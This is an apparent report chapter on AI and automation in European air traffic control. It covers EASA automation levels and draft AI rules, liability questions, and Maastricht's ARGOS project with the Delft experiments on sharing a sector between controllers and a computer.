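EASA (2026) described four main levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives the sublevels from the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper. The last column shows how SESAR matches the sublevels to the Master Plan scale for tools that use AI.

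| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does | Master Plan level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | None |
| 1A: augmentation | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision | 0 |
| 1B: decision assistance | Helps to choose a decision or action | Makes every decision | 1 |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically to help the person reach their goal | Keeps control and can override | 2 |
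| 2B: collaboration | Acts automatically towards a goal it shares with the person | Can override and remains mainly responsible | 3 |
| 3A: advanced automation, safeguarded | Decides and acts with full authority | Can step in when alerted | 4 |
| 3B: advanced automation, no human | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part | None |

Level 0 on the Master Plan scale is different from EASA's level 0. A display of predicted conflicts is level 0 on the Master Plan scale, but if it uses AI, it is level 1A on EASA's scale because a controller looks at it.

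The Master Plan and EASA scales match only approximately at 2A. Level 2 of the Master Plan scale requires the controller's approval, whereas EASA describes its level 2 more broadly, as automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. A developer who calls a tool "2A" therefore still has to specify whether the controller approves each clearance.

It may also be unclear whether a tool counts as AI. A conflict solver can qualify without learning from data. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides, lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management and includes search and optimisation methods under "logic- and knowledge-based" AI. But as the blog post explains, EASA excludes traditional programs in which people have written every rule and can trace it. So even if two tools both stop the climb at 33,000 feet, only one of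 them might fall under the AI rules.

### What the 2025 proposal asks for at levels 1 and 2

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules for public comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare for AI-based assistance (level 1) and teamwork between people and AI (level 2).

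At both levels, an organisation would have to define the conditions in which its system will operate and show that its data represent them. A conflict solver trained on data from quiet nights, for example, would not be suitable for summer thunderstorms. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article based on interviews about the proposal, adds that the organisation would need a risk assessment covering ordinary failures and new hazards specific to AI. It would also have to monitor performance in service, detect deviations and keep records for investigators.

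At level 1 the person makes every decision, so much depends on whether they understand the system's output and limits. At level 2 the system can also act, which makes override and recovery more important. EASA insists that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A centre that plans to return six flights to one controller, for example, would need to show convincingly that the controller could realistically handle them.

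EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, meaning how much harm its failure could cause. This part of the proposal could affect air traffic control more than the levels do. The potential harm could differ greatly between a system that shows a controller safe options and one that sends clearances directly to aircraft. A conflict solver might therefore be at a permitted level but perform too critical a function.

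The other limit bars a safety-related AI system from learning while in operation. Developers would have to train it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. So the gradually improving aid that Westin and colleagues suggested couldn't adapt by itself during a shift, although its developers could release a series of tested versions.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. Applied to air traffic control, this position would allow levels 1 and 2 of the Master Plan scale but rule out levels 3 and 4. The association also warns that an AI system may invent an answer at the limits of its operating conditions without alerting the user. This is a strong objection to level 4, where the computer has to detect its own limits.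 Better safeguards could in principle answer it, but they wouldn't answer the first objection, which doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

### Level 3 and a machine that oversees another

EASA (2026) extended its AI concept paper to level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, published in June and open for comment until 12 August. At this level, the human may be elsewhere or absent altogether. EASA uses the paper, which is not law, to develop guidance that could later become rules.

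According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 contains two new ideas for oversight. One is remote oversight, in which a person steps in only when the system alerts them. This is similar to the safeguarder role in the Master Plan, if the safeguarder is understood to be on call. Both depend on the system to detect the problem.

With delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the automation in place of a person. This could help with failures that the automation can't detect in itself, provided that the two systems are independent in practice. If both receive the same wrong altitude for a descending aircraft, both may classify the traffic as safe. The monitoring system would need another source of data, or at least a way to detect that the altitude is implausible.

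In Issue 03, EASA also suggests that a system with a "net safety benefit", meaning one that makes operations safer overall, could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents it may prevent. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a special EASA board would decide each case.

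The argument for this is that strict requirements can delay a tool that would prevent more accidents than it causes. But the developer has to demonstrate that benefit, and the less thoroughly engineers have checked the software, the less certain its safety is. The developer would also have to compare a conflict solver with controllers who already have good warning tools, since a comparison with unaided controllers would exaggerate its benefit.

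### What is still missing from the AI rules

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is supposed to connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. AIN reported in November 2025 that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

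The second stage matters for controllers because the general framework alone doesn't settle what an AI tool would change in their training or licences. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the official description of the rulemaking task, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on controller licences, air traffic service providers and ground equipment.

Technical standards are also unfinished. Corry (2026) reports in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that participants in November still discussed AI certification as a critical hurdle. ED-324, one of the emerging standards, covers how to develop and approve aviation products that contain AI.

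AI can still be approved in the meantime. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product when the general rules don't cover it. Developers who take this route are less certain about what they will have to show.

Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, as saying that EASA expects no approval of level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or of 3B systems before 2050. If so, AI-based tools would arrive very late for the Master Plan's target of level 2 by 2035. But these dates come from Mitchell, not EASA, and EASA's first proposal already covers level 2. Software that isn't AI could also help meet the target.

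### The delayed AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a general law with strict requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, good data and human oversight. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products.

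The delay has little direct effect on air traffic control, because the Act affects aviation through separate aviation rules. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. A control centre's compliance date therefore depends on those rules, which EASA is still drafting.

In a small change for aviation, the Omnibus also extended the Commission's duty to further articles of the civil aviation regulation, but left aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). A manufacturer of conflict-resolution tools can therefore still deal with aviation authorities. The amendment doesn't require EASA to wait, although the delay might make its work feel less urgent.

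### From a negligent controller to a defective product

Approving a system doesn't determine who pays damages or goes to court after an accident. Controllers in the SHAPE trials were already worried about liability. SESAR research produced the Legal Case, a method for examining liability while engineers can still change the design.

The analysts first describe the tool, its level of automation and the tasks of everyone involved. They then imagine failures and work out who might be liable for each, and on what legal grounds. Next, they look for ways to reduce or redistribute the risk, such as a design change, better training, a contract or insurance, and consider whether those affected would accept them. They write up the results for the people who will decide about the tool.

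For example, the computer might have the wrong altitude for another aircraft and clear the climbing flight to 33,000 feet, where that aircraft already is. Negligence depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. At level 2, a court could ask whether the controller should have noticed the error before accepting the solution. At level 3, it would have to ask whether the controller had a realistic chance to notice the clearance and override it. The smaller that chance, the harder it is to blame the controller, and the more attention turns to those who designed, bought and approved the system.

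Maastricht has used the Legal Case method for its automation project, ARGOS. According to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, liability is expected to shift from operators to organisations and producers, and its grounds from negligence to defectiveness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if its maker was careful. A new EU directive on product liability expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

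The first shift, to product liability, may be smaller for controllers than it sounds. Employers often already pay civil damages for their employees' mistakes, so an individual controller may have more to fear from criminal charges or losing a licence, and product liability removes neither risk.

Organisations can also face consequences when automation is not involved. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers. The controller on duty was working alone during maintenance that had disabled some of the equipment. With a higher level of automation, courts would have more management decisions to examine, including who set the computer's scope and how many flights it could return to one controller.

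The Legal Case can improve a design by showing where a controller would be responsible without enough time or information to act. It can't authorise the tool or bind a court. Its predictions depend on national law, which differs between the four countries whose airspace Maastricht controls.

### One conflict-resolution tool at three levels

The table applies the four meanings to an AI tool that resolves conflicts in an upper sector by changing aircraft's flight levels. It uses the 2025 Master Plan scale.

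| Meaning of "permissible" | Level 1: the tool shows safe options | Level 2: the tool proposes one solution and sends it if the controller accepts | Level 3: the tool sends its solution unless the controller overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the task | The options are safe and leave room for local needs | The solution fits the airspace and is still safe when the tool sends it | The solutions are good enough to send without a prior check by a person |
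| Workable for people | Controllers can compare the options faster than they could find their own | Controllers have time to check the solution and replace it | Controllers notice bad decisions, can override them in time and can take flights back |
| Accepted by controllers | Likely, because they still choose the solution | Uncertain, because they keep the decision but lose much of the problem-solving they enjoy | Doubtful, because the tool is past the tipping point that Bekier found |
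| Legally authorised | Needs a certificate for the equipment and a safety assessment by the centre; the proposed AI rules would treat it as 1B | As at level 1, with evidence that the tool sends only accepted clearances; roughly 2A | As at level 2, but with evidence that clearances are safe without approval and that overrides work; 2B |

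## Giving whole flights to the machine: the Maastricht plan

Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre plans to have a computer take complete charge of simple flights, while controllers handle the others much as they do now. The conflict-resolution tool in the table above, by contrast, would treat every flight in the sector alike.

### A hundred flights, two strategies

The table shows two strategies applied to an imaginary 100 flights in the same airspace. The function-based strategy raises the level of automation for all flights, while the constraint-based strategy fully automates a few flights and then adds more. The 100 flights make 4,950 possible pairs, and a "mixed pair" is one flight under the controller and one under the computer.

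| Stage | Function-based | Constraint-based | Mixed pairs (constraint-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The controller decides for all 100 | The controller decides for all 100 | 0 |
| Early | The computer proposes solutions for all 100, and the controller approves each one | The computer handles 10, the controller 90 | 900 |
| Middle | The computer decides for all 100, and the controller monitors them | The computer handles 50, the controller 50 | 2,500 |
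| Late | The computer handles all 100, and the controller steps in when asked | The computer handles 90, the controller 10 | 900 |

The function-based strategy changes the controller's job from solving conflicts to approving solutions and then to monitoring, while the constraint-based strategy keeps the job the same but applies it to fewer flights.

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst argue for the second strategy in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024). When a computer proposes and a person checks, the two work in series, and the person may have to analyse the traffic again. The paper compares the computer to a trainee whom an experienced controller has to watch. If each has its own flights, the computer and the controller can work in parallel. Controllers also keep detecting and solving conflicts, so they maintain their skills and know at least part of the traffic well.

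Another advantage is that the computer can be useful before it is good at everything. De Rooij connects this with the "cliff-edge" principle of Young and Stanton (2023), who advise against automating a function until the machine can perform it without a person. A computer that can resolve any conflict over Belgium may be decades away, but one that can handle a few overflights at night could be ready much sooner.

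The function-based strategy, however, helps with the flights that cause the most work. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a presentation on Maastricht's plans, reports that 80% of the centre's traffic climbs or descends. In a sample of 88 flights through the Brussels sectors, de Rooij found only 12 with no planned change of level. Such flights need little attention from controllers, so giving them to a computer saves little work. The function-based strategy also lets controllers get used to one new function at a time. Stopping at partial automation may even be better than automating fully, since de Rooij cites a 2016 air traffic control study by Martin and colleagues in which full automation performed worse overall than an intermediate level that involved both people and machines.

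The constraint-based strategy also has an awkward middle stage. If the computer got its flights at random, mixed pairs would be most common when the computer and the controllers each had half the traffic. Most of the mixed pairs in the table would never come near each other, but any conflict between the two flights in a pair would raise the question of who should solve it.

Eurocontrol calls the function-based strategy Path A and the constraint-based one Path B. According to its presentation, Path A inevitably leads to a stage where people monitor highly automated decisions. The presentation also defines this stage as one that engineers develop without enough regard for operators' needs. This makes the comparison rather unfair, because engineers could consult controllers at that stage too. The better objection to Path A is that people are bad at monitoring, and consulting controllers may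 not change that.

### What ARGOS is meant to do

Maastricht chose Path B. Its project is called ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System), and it began with the idea of a system for the quiet hours between 1 and 3 am. The centre has three objectives:

- to automate fully the planning that takes place before controllers handle the traffic
- to support controllers' decisions, and help carry them out, in complex traffic
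- to automate fully the separation of aircraft in basic traffic

Only the third objective is clearly constraint-based. The second raises the level of automation for flights that stay with the controller, so the plan combines the two strategies.

De Rooij describes three modes in which ARGOS could work. In the first, it suggests a plan for every flight and carries out those the controller approves, provided the flight has data link. In the second, an algorithm allocates some flights to ARGOS, which handles them alone. The controller handles the others and can take back any flight from ARGOS. This mode is close to level 4 of the Master Plan scale, with a list of flights as the predefined scope. In the third, ARGOS handles all the flights and alerts the controller to any outside its "comfort zone".

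Maastricht wants to introduce the first mode gradually so that controllers come to trust ARGOS before it acts alone. This is sensible, but controllers will first spend some time approving a computer's proposals, which Path B was supposed to avoid. De Rooij suggests that for complex flights it may be better to show controllers which clearances are safe and let them choose. Maastricht has had a display of this kind in service since 2024, showing which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes.

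### How far apart, and how far ahead

ARGOS first has to keep aircraft apart. It then tries to send each flight directly to its sector exit point and let it climb as early and descend as late as possible. It also has to keep flights inside the sector, sequence them at the exit and avoid constantly changing its solutions.

The required distance between two aircraft increases the further ahead ARGOS predicts. The figures below are in nautical miles, and the later ones come from Hendrickx, who was head of air traffic management development at Maastricht.

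| Prediction for | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 |
| One minute ahead | 5.5 | 6 |
| Eight minutes ahead | 6.5 | 8 |

The legal minimum is 5 nautical miles, so the margin at eight minutes doubled from 1.5 to 3. Neither presentation gives a reason, but a calculation suggests one. If the computer's estimate of an aircraft's speed is off by 20 knots, its predicted position will be off by about 2.7 nautical miles after eight minutes. Only the new margin covers that error. The disadvantage is that ARGOS will intervene unnecessarily more often. For example, if it predicts that two aircraft will pass 7 nautical miles apart in eight minutes, it has to act under the 2023 rule but did not have to under the 2019 rule.

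Better predictions would allow smaller margins. Hendrickx's more advanced requirements include a machine learning model that would predict speeds and rates of climb from factors such as aircraft type, airline and temperature. ARGOS would also have to keep flights out of active military areas and follow letters of agreement, which are standing arrangements between control centres or sectors on matters such as the level at which a flight is handed over.

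### Checking that the aircraft obeys

ARGOS would send its clearances by data link and compare them with data that the aircraft sends to the ground. A controller who gives a clearance by voice hears the pilot read it back and then watches the aircraft.

ARGOS would check a change of level by looking at the altitude the crew has selected. If it clears a flight to 33,000 feet and the crew selects 34,000, the ground system can detect the mistake before the aircraft passes 33,000. It would check a change of route by looking at the path the aircraft's computer predicts. It would confirm a new transponder code from the aircraft's replies to radar, and a change of radio frequency through a newer version of data link.

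Few aircraft can provide the route check yet. De Rooij reports that about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights (2.4%) had the necessary connection in 2024, and that the centre expected about 800 in 2026. That would be about 15% of the 2024 traffic. For the rest, the ground system would have to wait until radar showed whether the aircraft had turned. This matters because ARGOS first tries to give each flight a direct route to the exit.

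### Controllers in the project and its status in 2026

Maastricht involved controllers from the start through a group called the SMART team, as Kelly's guidelines for SHAPE recommend. Hendrickx reports that it is possible to discuss automation with controllers and that they don't see it as a threat. The presentation contains no survey to support this, and Hendrickx is a manager of the project. In its slogan, the centre promises controllers that they can concentrate on "the real, challenging work" and leave the routine to the machine. This fits what controllers told Bekier and colleagues they enjoyed about the job.

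The second prototype also had to answer questions a controller might ask about its decisions, such as why a flight was on a heading instead of a direct route or why it hadn't started to climb. For basic traffic, though, Eurocontrol itself rates ARGOS as only "moderately human-centric", because the controller would be "barely in the loop" and the system would not adapt to individual working styles.

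ARGOS still seems to be a prototype. On 23 July 2026 Eurocontrol signed a contract worth about €510,000 for a programmer to work on "ARGOS PROTO" (*Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC*). The contract can run for up to three years, so prototype work may continue until the middle of 2029. Eurocontrol also sought an interface programmer for ARGOS with experience of large operational systems and software safety standards, with tenders due on 22 June 2026 (*Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*). Maastricht may be preparing for an operational version, but a job requirement is weak evidence of how close it is. Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes ARGOS as a vision of the centre's next generation of air traffic control, in which the system would propose the best solutions and carry them out alone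 in conditions such as night traffic.

### Basic and non-basic flights

A basic flight needs little attention from the controller. The clearest example is an overflight that stays at a level no other aircraft is using. A non-basic flight might have to descend through several levels and across several routes.

Maastricht wants a computer to make this distinction as each flight approaches the sector. Simple rules are unreliable because the same flight can be easy or hard depending on the traffic around it. The climbing flight from the earlier sections, for example, only has to go from 32,000 to 34,000 feet. A rule that counted every change of up to 2,000 feet as basic would give that flight to the computer, even though another aircraft is descending into its path.

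De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, divide the difficulty of a flight into demands on attention and control. A winding route or an uncertain rate of climb needs more attention. Control is harder if the controller needs several clearances to solve a conflict, or if a small sector leaves little room to turn. These factors affect each other, so a computer can't simply add them up.

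A flight can also change category while crossing the sector. Once the climbing flight has reached 34,000 feet with no other aircraft in its way, it is basic. Maastricht could therefore let the computer take over partway, but frequent changes would make it harder for controllers to remember which flights are theirs.

### Six controllers choose for themselves

Delft University of Technology tested the idea of a shared sector in several experiments with Maastricht controllers. In the first, six controllers handled the same 95 minutes of simulated traffic (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021, *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control*). The simulation had 104 flights over the Netherlands and Germany, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time. The screen showed the controller's flights in green and the computer's in blue.

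The computer suggested who should take each flight, but the controllers could ignore its suggestions and hand over or take back any flight at any time. For two of the controllers, the suggestions depended on whether the flight had to change level by more than 2,000 feet. For another two, they depended on which of two sectors the flight entered first. The computer suggested that the fifth controller keep every flight and that the sixth delegate every flight.

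Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions, and only one seriously tried to follow them. Yet they all delegated most of their traffic to the computer, with each controller's median share falling between 58%, for the one who tried to follow the suggestions, and 94%.

These shares exaggerate how much of the work the computer did. The controllers controlled flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time, but they gave 51% of the clearances. They often took a flight, sent it on a direct route, made sure it was clear of other traffic and then gave it to the computer. One reason was that the computer could only change levels and couldn't give direct routes. The controllers' ratings of their workload were no lower when they had delegated more flights, which makes sense if they delegated them after doing the work.

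One controller handed over nearly everything to the automation, then began rerouting flights by hand as a "test" of it. De Rooij suspects the controller was bored. A centre might therefore need to guarantee controllers a minimum number of flights, even if the computer could handle more.

Each controller saw only one set of suggestions, so the experiment can't show which way of dividing flights is best. It does show that controllers may be willing to delegate flights. They had little trust in this computer after ten minutes of training but trusted it more by the end, mainly because they had seen it perform well. However, the researchers had programmed it never to fail.

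### Fifteen controllers rate single flights

The next question was whether a computer could recognise a complex flight. De Rooij and colleagues showed fifteen controllers 36 still radar pictures each, all of sectors they were licensed for. Each picture contained real traffic and one added flight. The controllers marked the other aircraft that made the added flight more complex to handle, then rated that flight's complexity from 0 to 100.

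The controllers mostly agreed on which aircraft mattered, usually those that might share a level with the added flight and would pass close to it. Of 4,492 aircraft that would never share a level with the added flight, they marked only 17, and no two controllers marked the same one. A machine learning model trained to make similar choices found 79 of the 89 aircraft that all the controllers for a sector had marked, and wrongly picked 8 others.

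The complexity rating was much harder to predict, and De Rooij reports that the model for it explained only 16% of the variation. The computer could predict which aircraft a controller would look at, but it was poor at estimating how difficult the flight would be, and ARGOS needs that estimate. De Rooij points out that the model left out factors such as whether a flight could reach its exit level without obstruction, so a better model may be possible.

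The researchers also asked the controllers how comfortable they would be with giving the added flight to a computer. A technical fault destroyed most of the answers, so there is still no threshold below which a flight counts as basic. De Rooij recommends leaving doubtful flights with the controller, because giving the controller a simple flight is only a small nuisance, while giving the computer a complex one could be a serious problem. A worse model would leave more flights in doubt and so fewer for ARGOS to take over.

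### By traffic flow or by interaction

In the last and most realistic experiment, de Rooij compared two ways of dividing the traffic. Fourteen controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once with each division, and half of them did so in the reverse order. This time they couldn't reassign flights between themselves and the computer. The computer could now give direct routes as well as change levels, and it accepted and transferred its own flights.

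Under the flow scheme, the computer got every flight that had to change level by less than 5,000 feet, plus all Amsterdam arrivals and departures, for a total of 51% of the flights. For the interaction scheme, de Rooij simulated the traffic in advance to find pairs of flights that would come within 10 nautical miles of each other, with predictions reaching eight minutes ahead. Both flights in a pair then went either to the computer or to the controller. The computer again got about half of the flights.

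The flow scheme would give the climbing flight to the computer because it climbs only 2,000 feet, but might leave the descending one to the controller. The interaction scheme would assign both flights to the computer or both to the controller, so whichever had them could stop the climb or delay the descent.

The table shows results for the first 20 minutes, because the two sides' shares of the traffic became very different after that. The opinions are about the whole run.

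| Result | Flow scheme | Interaction scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Flights under the controller | 48% | 45% |
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers together | 8 | 0 |
| Level clearances by each controller, on average | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked the scheme a great deal | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Nine of the controllers preferred the interaction scheme, two preferred the flow scheme and three were indifferent. With the interaction scheme, controllers used VERA, which projects two flights forward, less on mixed pairs and more on pairs of their own flights. The scheme was designed to produce this shift, which was statistically significant.

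The benefits for workload and efficiency were less certain. Workload was significantly lower only in the last five minutes, when controllers had 46% of the flights under the interaction scheme and 63% under the flow scheme, so having fewer flights may fully explain the difference. The total distance flown was slightly shorter under the interaction scheme for nine controllers and slightly longer for five, but the differences were a few miles in about 13,400 and were not significant.

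The conflict alerts, which look like the strongest result, were mostly due to a rule missing from the computer rather than to the flow scheme. A letter of agreement requires flights to Amsterdam to be down to 25,000 feet ten miles before they reach the exit point. The computer lacked this rule and descended them too late, into the path of a westbound flight that the controller was handling. Under the interaction scheme, the controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals themselves and brought them down in time. A computer with the rule might have avoided most of the alerts under either scheme.

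De Rooij accepts that the flow scheme might have done better with such a computer, but still recommends the interaction scheme because agreements can't prevent every interaction. This seems right in principle, but the interaction scheme will be harder to use with live traffic, where the computer has to predict interactions as flights arrive and can't simulate the whole period in advance.

### What the simulations left out

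De Rooij deliberately left out failures of the automation, so these experiments can't show whether controllers would notice one. The experiments also had no wind, bad weather, emergencies or pilot requests for a different route, which are common reasons for a basic flight to become non-basic.

One failure happened anyway, in the flow run of the last experiment, when one of the computer's flights didn't carry out a climb. A yellow warning appeared in the flight's label. Most of the controllers were surprised and couldn't immediately tell whether the computer, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. Nobody had planned to measure their reactions, but these would be a good subject for the next experiment, because controllers need to know what has failed to work out which other flights to worry about.

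All clearances went by data link, which removed the radio calls that make up much of a controller's workload. It is therefore hard to tell how many flights a controller could manage in a real shared sector. Pilots responded immediately in the first experiment and after ten seconds in the last, but controllers are used to delays of up to a minute. Each participant also worked without a coordinating controller.

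Most of these simplifications made the computer's task easier. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that controllers can share a sector with a computer when everything works, but they provide little evidence about what happens when something goes wrong.

### When a green flight meets a blue one

A mixed conflict, between a flight under the controller and one under the computer, occurred by chance in the first experiment. The controller failed to see the computer's flight come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" and learned of the conflict from the short-term conflict alert.

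This may be a common problem. In the last experiment, an eye tracker showed that controllers looked mostly where their own flights were, and that the interaction scheme made the difference clearer. De Rooij treats this as a sign that the two sides were working in parallel, as intended. But it also means that the controllers paid less attention to the blue flights, for which they were still responsible.

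In another Delft experiment, ten controllers first solved conflicts among their own flights, and then one or two of the computer's flights appeared on the screen. The time they needed to find conflicts depended mostly on the number of new flights and much less on the total. In a mixed conflict, at least one flight may be new to the controller, and time may be short.

Suppose the climbing flight belongs to the controller and the descending one to the computer. Both are heading for 34,000 feet. There are several possible rules for who must move:

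- **The controller always moves.** Both shared-sector experiments used this rule because the computer can't know what the controller is planning. In the last one the controllers couldn't take over blue flights, so they had to change their own flight even when it would have been easier for the computer to start a descent earlier. They disliked this and wanted a way to "nudge" the computer.
- **The computer always moves.** This saves the controller work but rules out every solution that involves the controller's flight. The two sides may also act at the same time. If the computer holds its flight at 35,000 feet while the controller stops the climb at 33,000, the only harm is a delay. If both of them turn their aircraft, they may create a new conflict.
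- **The flight that needs the smaller change moves.** Researchers have proposed this for flight-centric control, in which each controller follows certain flights through a large airspace instead of handling everything in one sector. It is efficient, but both sides have to learn the result early enough to act on it.

De Rooij recommends that the computer solve a mixed conflict if its own flight offers a simple solution, unless the controller claims the conflict. The computer should also warn the controller about any mixed conflict it won't solve. In the last experiment, it did this by marking the pair with VERA up to eight minutes ahead, six minutes before a short-term alert. Controllers liked the warnings, although some wanted to be able to silence them.

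The combination still needs a deadline, because a controller might claim the conflict with seven minutes left and then become busy with something else. There would have to be a rule for when the computer may act after all, and the controller would have to know when it is about to do so.

In the Delft experiments, the controller had final responsibility for every flight, including, in the last experiment, flights that the controller had no power to command. Almost all of the participating controllers said that in live work they should always be able to take over any flight, and ARGOS is supposed to allow this in its second mode. That would give them the authority that goes with the responsibility, but it wouldn't ensure that they notice when they need to use it. The experiments didn't test Eurocontrol's claim that ARGOS will be able to bring the controller back into the loop when necessary.

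Accounts of the final stage differ on who would be responsible. In de Rooij and colleagues' 2023 version, the computer would run an entire sector of basic traffic, and no controller would monitor it or be responsible for it. In de Rooij's 2025 thesis, ARGOS alerts a controller to difficult flights, and the controller then monitors them or takes them back. Under the first version, somebody else would have to answer for a collision, presumably the centre or the manufacturer. Maastricht expects liability to move in that direction after using the Legal Case method. Under the second, it is unclear whether the controller is responsible for a flight throughout or only after the alert.

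In mixed conflicts, responsibility could reasonably follow the rule on who must move. If the rule requires the computer to delay the descent and it fails to do so, the controller should not be held responsible unless they were warned in time to act. De Rooij warns that controllers could otherwise be blamed for following the automation when it is wrong and for not following it when they are wrong themselves.
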